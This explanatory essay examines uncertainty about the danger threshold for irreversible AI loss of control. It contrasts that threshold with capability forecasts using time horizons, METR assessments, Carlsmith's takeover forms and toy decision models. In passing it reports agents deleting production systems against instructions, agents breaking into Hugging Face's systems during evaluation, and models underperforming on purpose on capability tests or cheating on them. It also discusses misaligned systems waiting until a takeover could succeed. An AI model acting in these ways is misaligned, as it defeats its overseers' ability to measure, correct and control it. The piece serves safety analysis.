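# Uncertainty about which level of AI capability makes irreversible loss of control possible

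## What does it mean to lose control of AI beyond recovery?

In the study of AI risk, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. There has been no confirmed case. Researchers and governments take the possibility seriously because AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, often with access to networks and other software, and because a system that people could neither correct nor switch off might do irreversible harm. Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than today's, and people often confuse two questions about them. The first is what future AI systems will be able to do and when, which is the subject of a capability forecast. The second is how capable AI systems would have to be to take control from people permanently. The lowest level that would be enough, in given circumstances, is the danger threshold,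 and nobody knows what it is.

### Costly or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI published in February, describes scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps.

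The newer wording covers two very different situations, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on the difference between them. If recovery is extremely costly, governments need plans to isolate networks, deny the AI computing power and, in the worst case, shut down the electricity supply. If recovery is impossible, no response plan helps, so all the useful work has to happen beforehand. He adds that impossible recovery need not mean extinction, since people might survive but be marginalized and unable to change their future.

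Other definitions require much less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the first brief from its scientific panel on AI, similarly defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Neither definition requires the loss to last, so on a broad reading, loss of control has already happened many times.

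Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to organise these meanings. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They rated each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used these ratings to define three bands.

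Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for events that do some harm but that people can easily stop, and they do not count these as loss of control. In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

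Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, with difficulty. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. The AI resists removal, but people take the machines offline and slowly recover.

Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios belong to it, and all four end in human extinction.

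The bands are useful, but their borders are rough. The lower one is set at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 American government risk assessment. The paper also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its graph has no place for an event that does little damage but is permanent, or one that is ruinous but brief. It leaves out human disempowerment because the outcome is so uncertain, which is a real gap if the question is irreversibility. A world in which people lived comfortably but could never again overrule the machines might show little economic damage, yet it would be as persistent as extinction. Irreversible loss of control has to include that outcome. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also collects accounts in which it takes years.

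### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control, and capability, the ability to do what is required, is only one of them. The system must also have the propensity, or tendency, to use that capability in harmful ways, and its surroundings must give it the opportunity.

Suppose that a company installs one model in two places. As a customer-service chatbot, it can do little besides answer questions. With access to cloud computing, it may be able to start new machines or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even though its capability is the same. Propensity can also vary independently of capability. One model might be able to disable a monitoring program but never do it, while another tries at every chance and fails. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic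 General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match its developers' intentions, stays controllable, but that strong enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control.

A capability threshold concerns only what a system can do. Crossing the danger threshold would make irreversible loss of control possible, but the world could stay above it unharmed for years if the systems had no tendency to use their dangerous capabilities. Where the threshold lies depends partly on the opportunities a system has. Gruetzemacher argues that hardware requiring cryptographic authorisation, or energy supplies that humans can physically shut down, could make recovery costly rather than impossible. The AI would then need more capability to escape human control permanently, so the definition of the danger threshold has to include the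 words "in given circumstances".

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The agents were capable enough to break in, but people stopped the incident, and it is no evidence that the agents could have kept people from regaining control. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

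Capability and propensity are harder to separate in tests than in theory, because testers can learn what a model can do only by watching what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A tester who saw only the scores could mistake this propensity to underperform for an inability. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test, is partly meant to rule out this mistake.

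The evidence on both is thin so far. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties, including abilities such as self-copying and tendencies such as reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole without doing the task). Their overall verdict on loss of control is "weakly plausible", which grades the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The models tested all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade doesn't cover the newer systems that people now worry about.

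The best-known measure of general AI capability is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how its success rate changes with the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which that rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. It may finish them in minutes, and it may also fail at some tasks that a person would find quick. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and faster than that in recent years. Researchers can use time horizons to track AI progress, but cannot determine from them alone how long a horizon an AI would need for a takeover.

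### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a boiler bursts, they find out why and build a better one. The fear about AI is that one kind of failure would leave nobody able to build a better system afterward. The "first critical try" is the first occasion on which people could not recover if alignment failed.

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the vague idea of losing control of AI beyond recovery precise by tying it to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Until AI systems hold such a position, even a hostile one would fail. Once they hold it, people are safe only as long as the systems do not try, so safety depends on the systems' motives and can no longer rest on their weakness.

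One AI agent or many could hold this advantage, and Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of it. In the unilateral form, one agent could take over without help from any other. He thinks the world should aim never to let this arise, by keeping everyone else strong enough relative to each system. In the coordination form, a group of agents could organise themselves to take over together. This is harder to prevent, because the natural defence against a powerful AI agent is another powerful AI agent, and the defenders might join the attack. The two correlation forms need no organising. If many agents sought power within a short period, each for its own reasons, they might overwhelm people before anyone could respond. A war or natural disaster could set them all off at once. Over a long period, separate attempts would also add up, but people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

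Thousands of AI agents might be able to take over together once companies and armies depended on them, even if each agent was too weak to do so alone. The danger threshold for individual ability would then be lower for a group than for a single agent, and testing one agent in isolation could miss it.

Carlsmith also thinks that talk of first tries can mislead. Any disaster that must never happen must be avoided the first time, which alone is no cause for alarm if the disaster is very unlikely. The Moon landing succeeded on the first attempt because engineers could learn enough beforehand in settings where less was at stake. People can also learn from failures short of catastrophe. They might catch an AI system trying to seize power, stop it, and study what went wrong. The worry therefore depends on a further premise, that people will not learn enough from low-stakes settings about the high-stakes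 one. The main reason to believe this is that a misaligned AI might work against the people studying it, and behave well for as long as it was too weak to win.

He remarks in passing that the first critical try could be under way without anyone knowing. He adds that an attempt at takeover has some probability of success, so there may be no single system that gains the advantage, only a series of systems with better and better odds. He also notes that relying on an AI's inability is a gamble. Developers who say that a system is safe because it could not take over are making a critical try that depends on that claim. If they have set the danger threshold too high, they will discover the mistake when a system takes over.

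### Learning from each release

There is a strong case for iterative deployment, in which developers release systems in small steps and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. Today's fairly general AI systems cannot disempower humanity. Capability has grown quickly but mostly by increments, so each new system resembles one that people have already watched in use. Use also exposes faults that laboratories miss, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes about the reliability of AI agents. Developers can correct those faults before the next release, and they can use earlier systems to help with safety research. By the time any system comes near the power to defeat everyone else, people will have had many attempts at aligning its predecessors. On this view, "first try" is the wrong name for a system that disempowered humanity, because it would be the last of a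 long line of tries.

The argument assumes only that people can survive failures and learn from them, not that the failures are harmless or that anyone has solved alignment in advance.

But all of those tries take place below the danger threshold, and the argument does not include an estimate of how many there will be. Nobody has shown that time horizon is the right scale for danger, but suppose for illustration that it is, that the best current system has a horizon of ten hours, and that each release doubles it. If the threshold were 160 hours, about a month's work, developers would get three more releases below it (at 20, 40 and 80 hours), and the fourth would reach it. If it were 2,000 hours, about a working year, they would get seven. The same practice would therefore yield less than half as many lessons with the lower threshold.

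Lessons from weaker systems must also apply to stronger ones. When a system too weak to take over behaves well, its behavior is equally consistent with having good motives and with waiting until it can succeed. The next system may be only slightly more capable but face a different choice, because an attempt to take over would succeed. This problem remains even if capability improves smoothly. Bollinger and colleagues raise a related problem for regulators, arguing that revising rules based on experience in deployment assumes people can reverse what went wrong, which may not be possible after a loss of control.

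A defender of iterative deployment can answer that some system will probably try to take control too early and fail, which would be a clear warning. That may well be right, but it depends on the system misjudging its chances or not caring about them, and on people responding before the next release. Small steps are better than large ones wherever the threshold lies, but nobody can tell how much safer they are without some idea of how far away the threshold is.

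### Thresholds in nature and thresholds in policy

A company threshold is a capability level in an AI developer's safety policy that triggers extra safeguards. It need not match the danger threshold, and using the same word for both can cause confusion. The difference is like that between the speed limit on a bend, which somebody chose, and the speed at which a car would leave the road there, which depends on its tyres and the rain. A sensible authority sets the limit well below the speed at which cars leave the road, but it needs a rough idea of that speed to do so.

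Whether a model crosses a company threshold therefore does not show whether loss of control is possible. Developers also have no agreed danger threshold to adopt in their policies. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities and propensities loss of control would require, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or the level at which they become dangerous. They gave up on a capability-based scheme for the time being and turned to limits on where AI systems run and what they may access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that experts disagree about the combination and level of capabilities required. It adds that even with agreed thresholds, capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well, which would make it hard to tell when a system had crossed one.

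## How does forecasting what AI can do differ from knowing which level is dangerous?

People state both AI forecasts and danger thresholds as levels of ability, so it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on the other. A little notation keeps them apart. Let C(t) be the capability of the best AI system at time t, on some agreed scale, and let T be the danger threshold on the same scale. The crossing date is the first t at which C(t) ≥ T. A capability forecast estimates the path C(t), and it gives no date for danger until someone supplies a value for T. (T may also move as the world around the AI changes, but a fixed T is enough here.)

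Benchmarks and trend lines are evidence about C but not, by themselves, about T. Two worlds could have identical AI systems, tests and trends but different values of T. In one, a system with a time horizon of 40 hours could take control permanently. In the other, people have better defences, so a system would need a time horizon of 2,000 hours. Any given benchmark score is equally likely in both worlds, so under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, no number of scores would change the odds between them.

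Evidence about how a takeover would work, such as how many machines a rogue system would need or how quickly people could cut them off, would change estimates of where the threshold lies. The lack of any takeover so far is some evidence that today's systems aren't far above the threshold, since one of them might otherwise have tried and succeeded. But it is only weak evidence, because a system above the threshold may have no tendency to try.

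Forecasters can also correct their predictions of what AI can do as events unfold. *If Anyone Builds It* notes, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI systems won gold in July 2025, and forecasters could see that they had expected progress to be too slow. Guesses about which level of capability is dangerous have had no comparable test.

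### One forecast, three thresholds

Suppose, for illustration, that the best system has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and that everyone knows it will double every four months. If C₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon reaches the threshold T after d × log₂(T/C₀) months. The table gives the result for three values of T, with doubling times of four and two months.

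| Danger threshold T | Doublings needed from 16 hours | Crossing date, doubling every 4 months | Crossing date, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.3 | about 5 months | about 3 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | about 14 months | about 7 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | about 28 months | about 14 months |

Even if we assume a perfect forecast, with capability doubling every four months, AI could cross the threshold T anywhere from 5 to 28 months from now. The whole spread comes from uncertainty about T, so better benchmarks would not narrow it. Exponential growth does make the range of dates narrower than the range of thresholds would suggest, because the highest value of T is fifty times the lowest but fewer than six doublings away from it.

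The last column matters because a constant doubling time is an assumption. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and produces the best-known time-horizon measurements, investigated the AI company Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Those scores come from a general capability index, so the figure does not translate directly into time horizons. If horizons sped up by about as much, the spread in the table would shrink from 23 months to 11. A mistake about T would then shift the crossing date by fewer months, but only because all three crossings would come sooner.

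### Hours of what?

The example also assumes that C and T are on the same scale, which is a problem when they are measured as time horizons. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that can be scored automatically. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

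Even within software, the time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. So a claim that danger begins at 167 hours is incomplete without the kind of task.

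An AI agent's success also varies among tasks of similar length. In METR's example, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If taking control depended on a few particular tasks, it would matter which of these groups they fell into, and the average doesn't show that.

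Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost in proportion to that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mildly supports the example above, which uses only long tasks, but there are few long tasks to check it on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks last eight hours or longer, even after METR (2026) more than doubled their number in January.

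### When a forecaster moves the requirement

The same split appears in real forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group has to extrapolate a capability and also decide what level is enough to meet that definition. This milestone concerns automation and may not coincide with the danger threshold.

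In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the requirement. He had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months, even if AI progresses exactly as he had expected.

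His other reasons concerned the path of capability. The group switched to METR's newer task suite, added results for three recent models, and revised its estimates of the present doubling time; his fell from 5.5 months to 4. Changes to the requirement and to the path of capability interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the total shift in the forecast between them. At the old doubling time, the same cut in the requirement would have moved the forecast almost nine months earlier.

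Kokotajlo most likely changed the requirement because he saw the model do more useful work than he had expected from a system with its measured horizon. That is evidence about how horizons relate to real coding, which he could not have got by extending the trend line.

Others have picked different levels for different milestones. Redwood Research suggested in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI research might start to speed up substantially when time horizons reach one month. By August 2026, AI Futures forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead considered it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They still have to decide how much of a speed-up is enough, but this measure is closer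 to what they want to predict.

In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts of how fast AI would advance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

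Predicting when AI will reach a capability milestone is different from predicting when humans could lose control of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He separately considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity could pass a point of no return that year. The second judgment also depends on what such a system could do to people and what they could do to stop it.

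### METR's 20-hour figure

METR has tried to connect horizons to danger directly. In August 2025 it published an evaluation of whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). METR considered two routes to a takeover. AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or it might replicate itself and keep the resources it needed to operate without people. METR judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to make either route possible.

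That November, METR made a similar assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. This time it estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach within six months. It resampled its past data to get a range of possible growth rates, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models 60 days before the release. Its estimate was the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was shorter than either route to catastrophe would require.

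METR therefore treated 20 hours as a lower bound on T for these two routes, without saying how much higher T lies. Its reasons had little to do with the trend. It had found that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A system replicating on its own would have to evade police and fraud investigators, which requires reliability at much more complicated work. On the tenfold speed-up, METR argued that checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so researchers could not work ten times faster unless they stopped doing most of that checking.

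Measured horizons have since come close to the 20-hour floor and may have passed it. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was the first to measure above 16 hours, where METR considers its figures unreliable. The news site The Decoder pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the model's estimated horizon is about 11 hours, which is below the floor. The estimate is above the floor if METR counts them as successes (more than 270 hours) or leaves them out (about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours).

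METR does not regard any of these three numbers as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its June report does not restate or revise a time horizon at which it would become concerned. METR's other recent work also gives less weight to time horizons. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for analyses of developers' internal incidents, of whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and of how much AI is speeding up research.

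METR is still working to measure C better. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

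Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the crossing comes later for every value of T. Each doubling would also take longer, so the dates in the table would lie further apart, and the same uncertainty about T would mean a wider range of possible dates.

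### Smooth skill, sudden outcome

Even if AI improves smoothly, an accurate forecast of that trend can miss a sudden change in AI's effects on the world. In the usual Elo system for chess, for example, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. Suppose a program starts 800 rating points behind a human champion and gains 50 every year. At first it scores about 1%. After eight years it scores 9%, after sixteen 50%, and after twenty-four 91%. Its skill grew by the same amount in each eight-year period, but its score rose by about 8 percentage points in the first and about 41 in each of the next two.

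The change is even sharper in a long match. Suppose the two play 100 games, with no draws. When the program is 70 points behind, it wins about 40% of single games but has only about a 2% chance of winning the match. When it is 70 points ahead, its chance of winning the match is about 97%. At 50 points a year, it goes from 2% to 97% in less than three years. An attempt to take control might resemble a long match, since it would probably involve many contests with the people trying to stop it.

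METR's argument about checking code leads to the same kind of jump. If people must still do a fixed share of the work, research cannot speed up by more than one divided by that share, even if AI does everything else instantly. Reducing the human share by ten percentage points raises this limit from 2 times to 2.5 times if the share starts at 50%, but from about 9 times to 100 times if it starts at 11%.

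Loss of control need not be sudden. The abilities needed to take control might arrive years apart, and people might notice partial successes on the way, as they would notice a chess program starting to win occasional games against the champion. But the program's rating rises just as steadily when it starts winning matches as it did before, so a forecaster who predicted that rating correctly every year would still need the champion's rating to predict when the wins would start. Predicting loss of control similarly requires a measure of how well people could resist, which time-horizon data do not contain.

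## Would a perfect capability forecast help if the danger threshold were not located?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superhuman AI with today's methods will kill everybody. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they compare AI companies to people "climbing a ladder in the dark". Every rung multiplies the companies' money by five except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

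A perfect capability forecast would tell AI developers when they will reach each level of capability, but not when irreversible loss of control becomes possible, because they would not know which level makes it possible. The forecast might still help them decide whether to keep building more capable systems.

Suppose that the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of the first ten, and that a company cares only about its money and treats the catastrophe as losing all of it. Because each rung multiplies its money by five, the company gains on average from any step with less than an 80% chance of disaster. It would climb nine rungs if it survived that long, and the chance of killing everyone on the way would be 90%.

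*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The objection applies to the ladder, which assumes that a fatal rung exists. But the ladder is still a useful model of what people should do if they believe a threshold exists but can't locate it.

### The chance that the next step is fatal

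Let F(c) be the probability that the danger threshold lies at or below capability c. If the best system has reached c without crossing it, the chance that a further step of size d will cross it is the hazard:

h = [F(c + d) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)]

The numerator is the probability that the threshold lies in the new stretch. The denominator is the probability left after ruling out everything below c.

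If the danger threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten capability levels, the first step has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing it. If that step is safe, nine candidates remain, so the risk rises to 1 in 9 for the second step and, if that is also safe, to 1 in 8 for the third.

This result depends on the prior, the distribution that people start with. A memoryless prior, F(c) = 1 − e^(−λc), gives a hazard of 1 − e^(−λd). This doesn't depend on c, so the next step is as dangerous as the first, however high the climbers are. A heavy-tailed prior leaves substantial probability on very high thresholds, and its hazard falls as they climb. In one example, the chance that the threshold lies above rung k is 9/(9 + k). A climber could arrive at this prior by assuming that every rung has the same unknown chance of being fatal. Each safe rung is then evidence that the chance is low.

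| Step | Ten equally likely rungs | Memoryless prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 10% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |

Three climbers could therefore agree about the first step, survive the same eight steps, and disagree about the ninth by a factor of nine.

Survival would show only slowly which of them had the right prior. The chance of surviving the first three steps is 70% with ten equally likely rungs, 73% with the memoryless prior and 75% with the heavy-tailed one, so three safe steps barely favour any prior over the others. The chances of surviving nine steps are 10%, 39% and 50%. Nine safe steps would therefore favour the heavy-tailed prior over the ten rungs by five to one, but if the threshold did lie among the ten rungs, the climbers would probably have crossed it before collecting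 that evidence.

Whether risk appears to fall with each step also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon has a 10% hazard. Going from 16 hours to 32 then has a 10% hazard, but adding another 16 hours, from 32 to 48, has a hazard of only about 6% because it is less than a full doubling. This prior is memoryless in doublings and heavy-tailed in hours. The same belief can therefore imply that risk per step is constant or falling, depending on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale tracks danger.

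### What the two sides assume

People in this debate rarely state a prior, but their arguments often imply one. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot predict exactly when dangerous AI will arrive. They compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said when the first would be ready. They do claim to know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous, which puts a ceiling on the threshold without locating it. With a ceiling, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has, must eventually rise, and it reaches 100% for the step that reaches the ceiling. On such a prior, a long run of safe releases is no reason to feel safe about the next one.

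Supporters of iterative deployment often treat a run of safe releases as a reason for confidence. If the absence of a catastrophe alone reassures them, they implicitly hold something like the heavy-tailed prior. Someone who thinks past safe releases don't change the risk of the next one holds the memoryless prior.

Sceptics may think that there is no threshold. Suppose a sceptic gives this a 50% probability and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten capability levels. The first step then has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. After nine safe steps, the sceptic's confidence that no threshold exists has risen to 91%, but the chance that the tenth step crosses one has also risen, to 9.1%. A sceptic can therefore grow more confident while the next step grows more dangerous, at least until AI has passed every level where the threshold might have been.

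### What each kind of knowledge is worth

We can calculate the value of a forecast in a toy case. As before, the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of ten. A developer gains 1 for each rung it climbs safely, loses 100 if it reaches or passes the fatal one, and may stop at any time.

To give the forecast something to predict, suppose that each new system is either one or two capability levels above the last, with equal probability. A developer without a forecast learns the size of the jump only once the system exists, but one with a perfect forecast knows it in advance and can reduce a two-level jump to one level.

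A developer that knows neither the size of the jump nor the threshold should stay where it is, because a single step is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average and a double jump is worth −18.4. A forecast of the jump's size lets the developer avoid the double jump, but the single step is still worth −9.1 and later steps are worse. The developer should stay where it is with or without the forecast, so the forecast doesn't improve its expected outcome.

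If the developer knows the threshold but has no forecast, it can climb safely until it is one or two rungs below the fatal one, but must then stop because the next jump might be two rungs. This earns 3.88 on average. If it also has a forecast, it can always climb to the rung just below the fatal one, which earns 4.5 on average.

| What the developer knows | Average result if crossing costs 100 | Average result if crossing costs 5 |
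|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.86 |
| Forecast only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Threshold only | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Both | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Information is valuable when it changes a decision. If crossing the danger threshold means a loss of 100, the forecast alone does not change any decision. If the loss is only 5, the developer should take some risks, and the forecast helps it avoid jumping too far. But the forecast adds only 0.14 in value, compared with about 3 for knowing the threshold.

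The forecast's value of zero depends on the numbers in the toy case. At a loss of 100, a single step is worth taking only if its hazard is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. A developer confident that the hazard was lower than that would climb, and would have some use for the forecast. However, 100 times the gain from one release is a modest estimate of the harm from permanent loss of control. The toy case also has only one climber. If rivals will keep climbing regardless, a developer that stops does not eliminate the danger.

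### What a forecast does buy

A forecast becomes more useful once people know something about the threshold, even if they can't locate it. Suppose they are sure that the first three rungs are safe. Without a forecast, a developer that lands on the second rung should stop there, because a double jump would take it to the fourth. It gains 2.25 on average under this rule. With a forecast, it can climb exactly three rungs and gain 3. METR did much the same when it used a forecast to judge how long models would stay below its 20-hour floor.

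Forecasts also give people time to prepare. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the next system is forecast to arrive in eight, the developer knows it must either delay the system by four months or release it without the safeguard. Without the forecast, it might discover the problem only once the system was running. Some safeguards, such as a reliable way to cut off computing power, are worth having wherever the threshold lies, and may raise it. The forecast helps less with safeguards that are too expensive to use all the time, because the developer has to decide at which capability level to switch them on, and that depends on where the threshold lies.

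A perfect forecast would also help people avoid accidental jumps in capability, but smaller steps reduce the danger only if people can learn something between them that might make them stop. The chance of getting through a series of steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and under the hazard formula that product reduces to 1 − F(c) at the highest level reached. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten rungs, climbing nine rungs carries a 90% chance of crossing it, whether in single steps or in one leap.

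### How economists treat an unknown threshold

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for pollution. In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) studied a planner who doesn't know what level of pollution would trigger a disaster. They found that this uncertainty creates a range of pollution levels at which the best choice is to keep pollution where it is.

Liski and Salanié (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. Below the interval, the planner should climb to its lower edge, where the benefit of going slightly higher equals the hazard multiplied by the damage. Inside the interval, the planner should stay put, because going higher isn't worth the risk and going back gives up benefits to leave a level that has already turned out to be safe. In the toy case with a loss of 5, a developer starting at the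 bottom has no reason to go beyond the fourth rung, but one that has already reached the sixth safely should stay there.

Their proof assumes that the hazard never falls as the capability level rises. This holds for the ten equal rungs and the memoryless prior, but not for the heavy-tailed prior. If the hazard falls, a planner might accept a step that isn't worth its own risk in order to reach the safer steps beyond it.

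In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Lemoine and Traeger built an unknown threshold into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), gives every temperature between the highest reached so far and a ceiling the same chance of being the threshold. This is the continuous version of the ten rungs. With their ceiling of 4.27°C, the chance that another tenth of a degree crosses the threshold is about 3% at 1°C of warming and 8% at 3°C.

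Lemoine and Traeger's planner responds only moderately to the threshold. In the 2012 version, the strongest tipping point lowers the optimal peak temperature from 3.3°C to 2.8°C. Under the planner's own prior, this policy still has a nearly 60% chance of crossing the threshold, counting from the 2005 temperature, compared with over 70% for a planner who ignores the threshold. Running such a risk can be sensible in their model because people can still act after the climate tips, for example by cutting emissions faster. The hazard formula carries over to AI, but the moderate response does not, because permanent loss of control would take away people's ability to act afterward.

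They also consider a planner who particularly dislikes risks with poorly known odds. In theory, this dislike could make the planner more or less cautious, but in their climate model it slightly raises the best carbon tax. The odds are at least as poorly known for AI, where nobody can defend a particular F with much confidence.

### If a crossing does not show at once

The calculations so far assume that the climbers know immediately whether a step was fatal. Liski and Salanié drop this assumption. They describe a skater who moves out over thinner and thinner ice. The first crack is the trigger, but the skater falls in only later, when the ice gives way. The skater may hear the crack, but the planner in their model can observe only the catastrophe. A planner who has seen no catastrophe may therefore have already triggered one.

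They call the probability of this the legacy of the past. If m is the highest level reached so far, and p is the prior probability that no catastrophe would have happened by now, then

legacy = 1 − [1 − F(m)] / p

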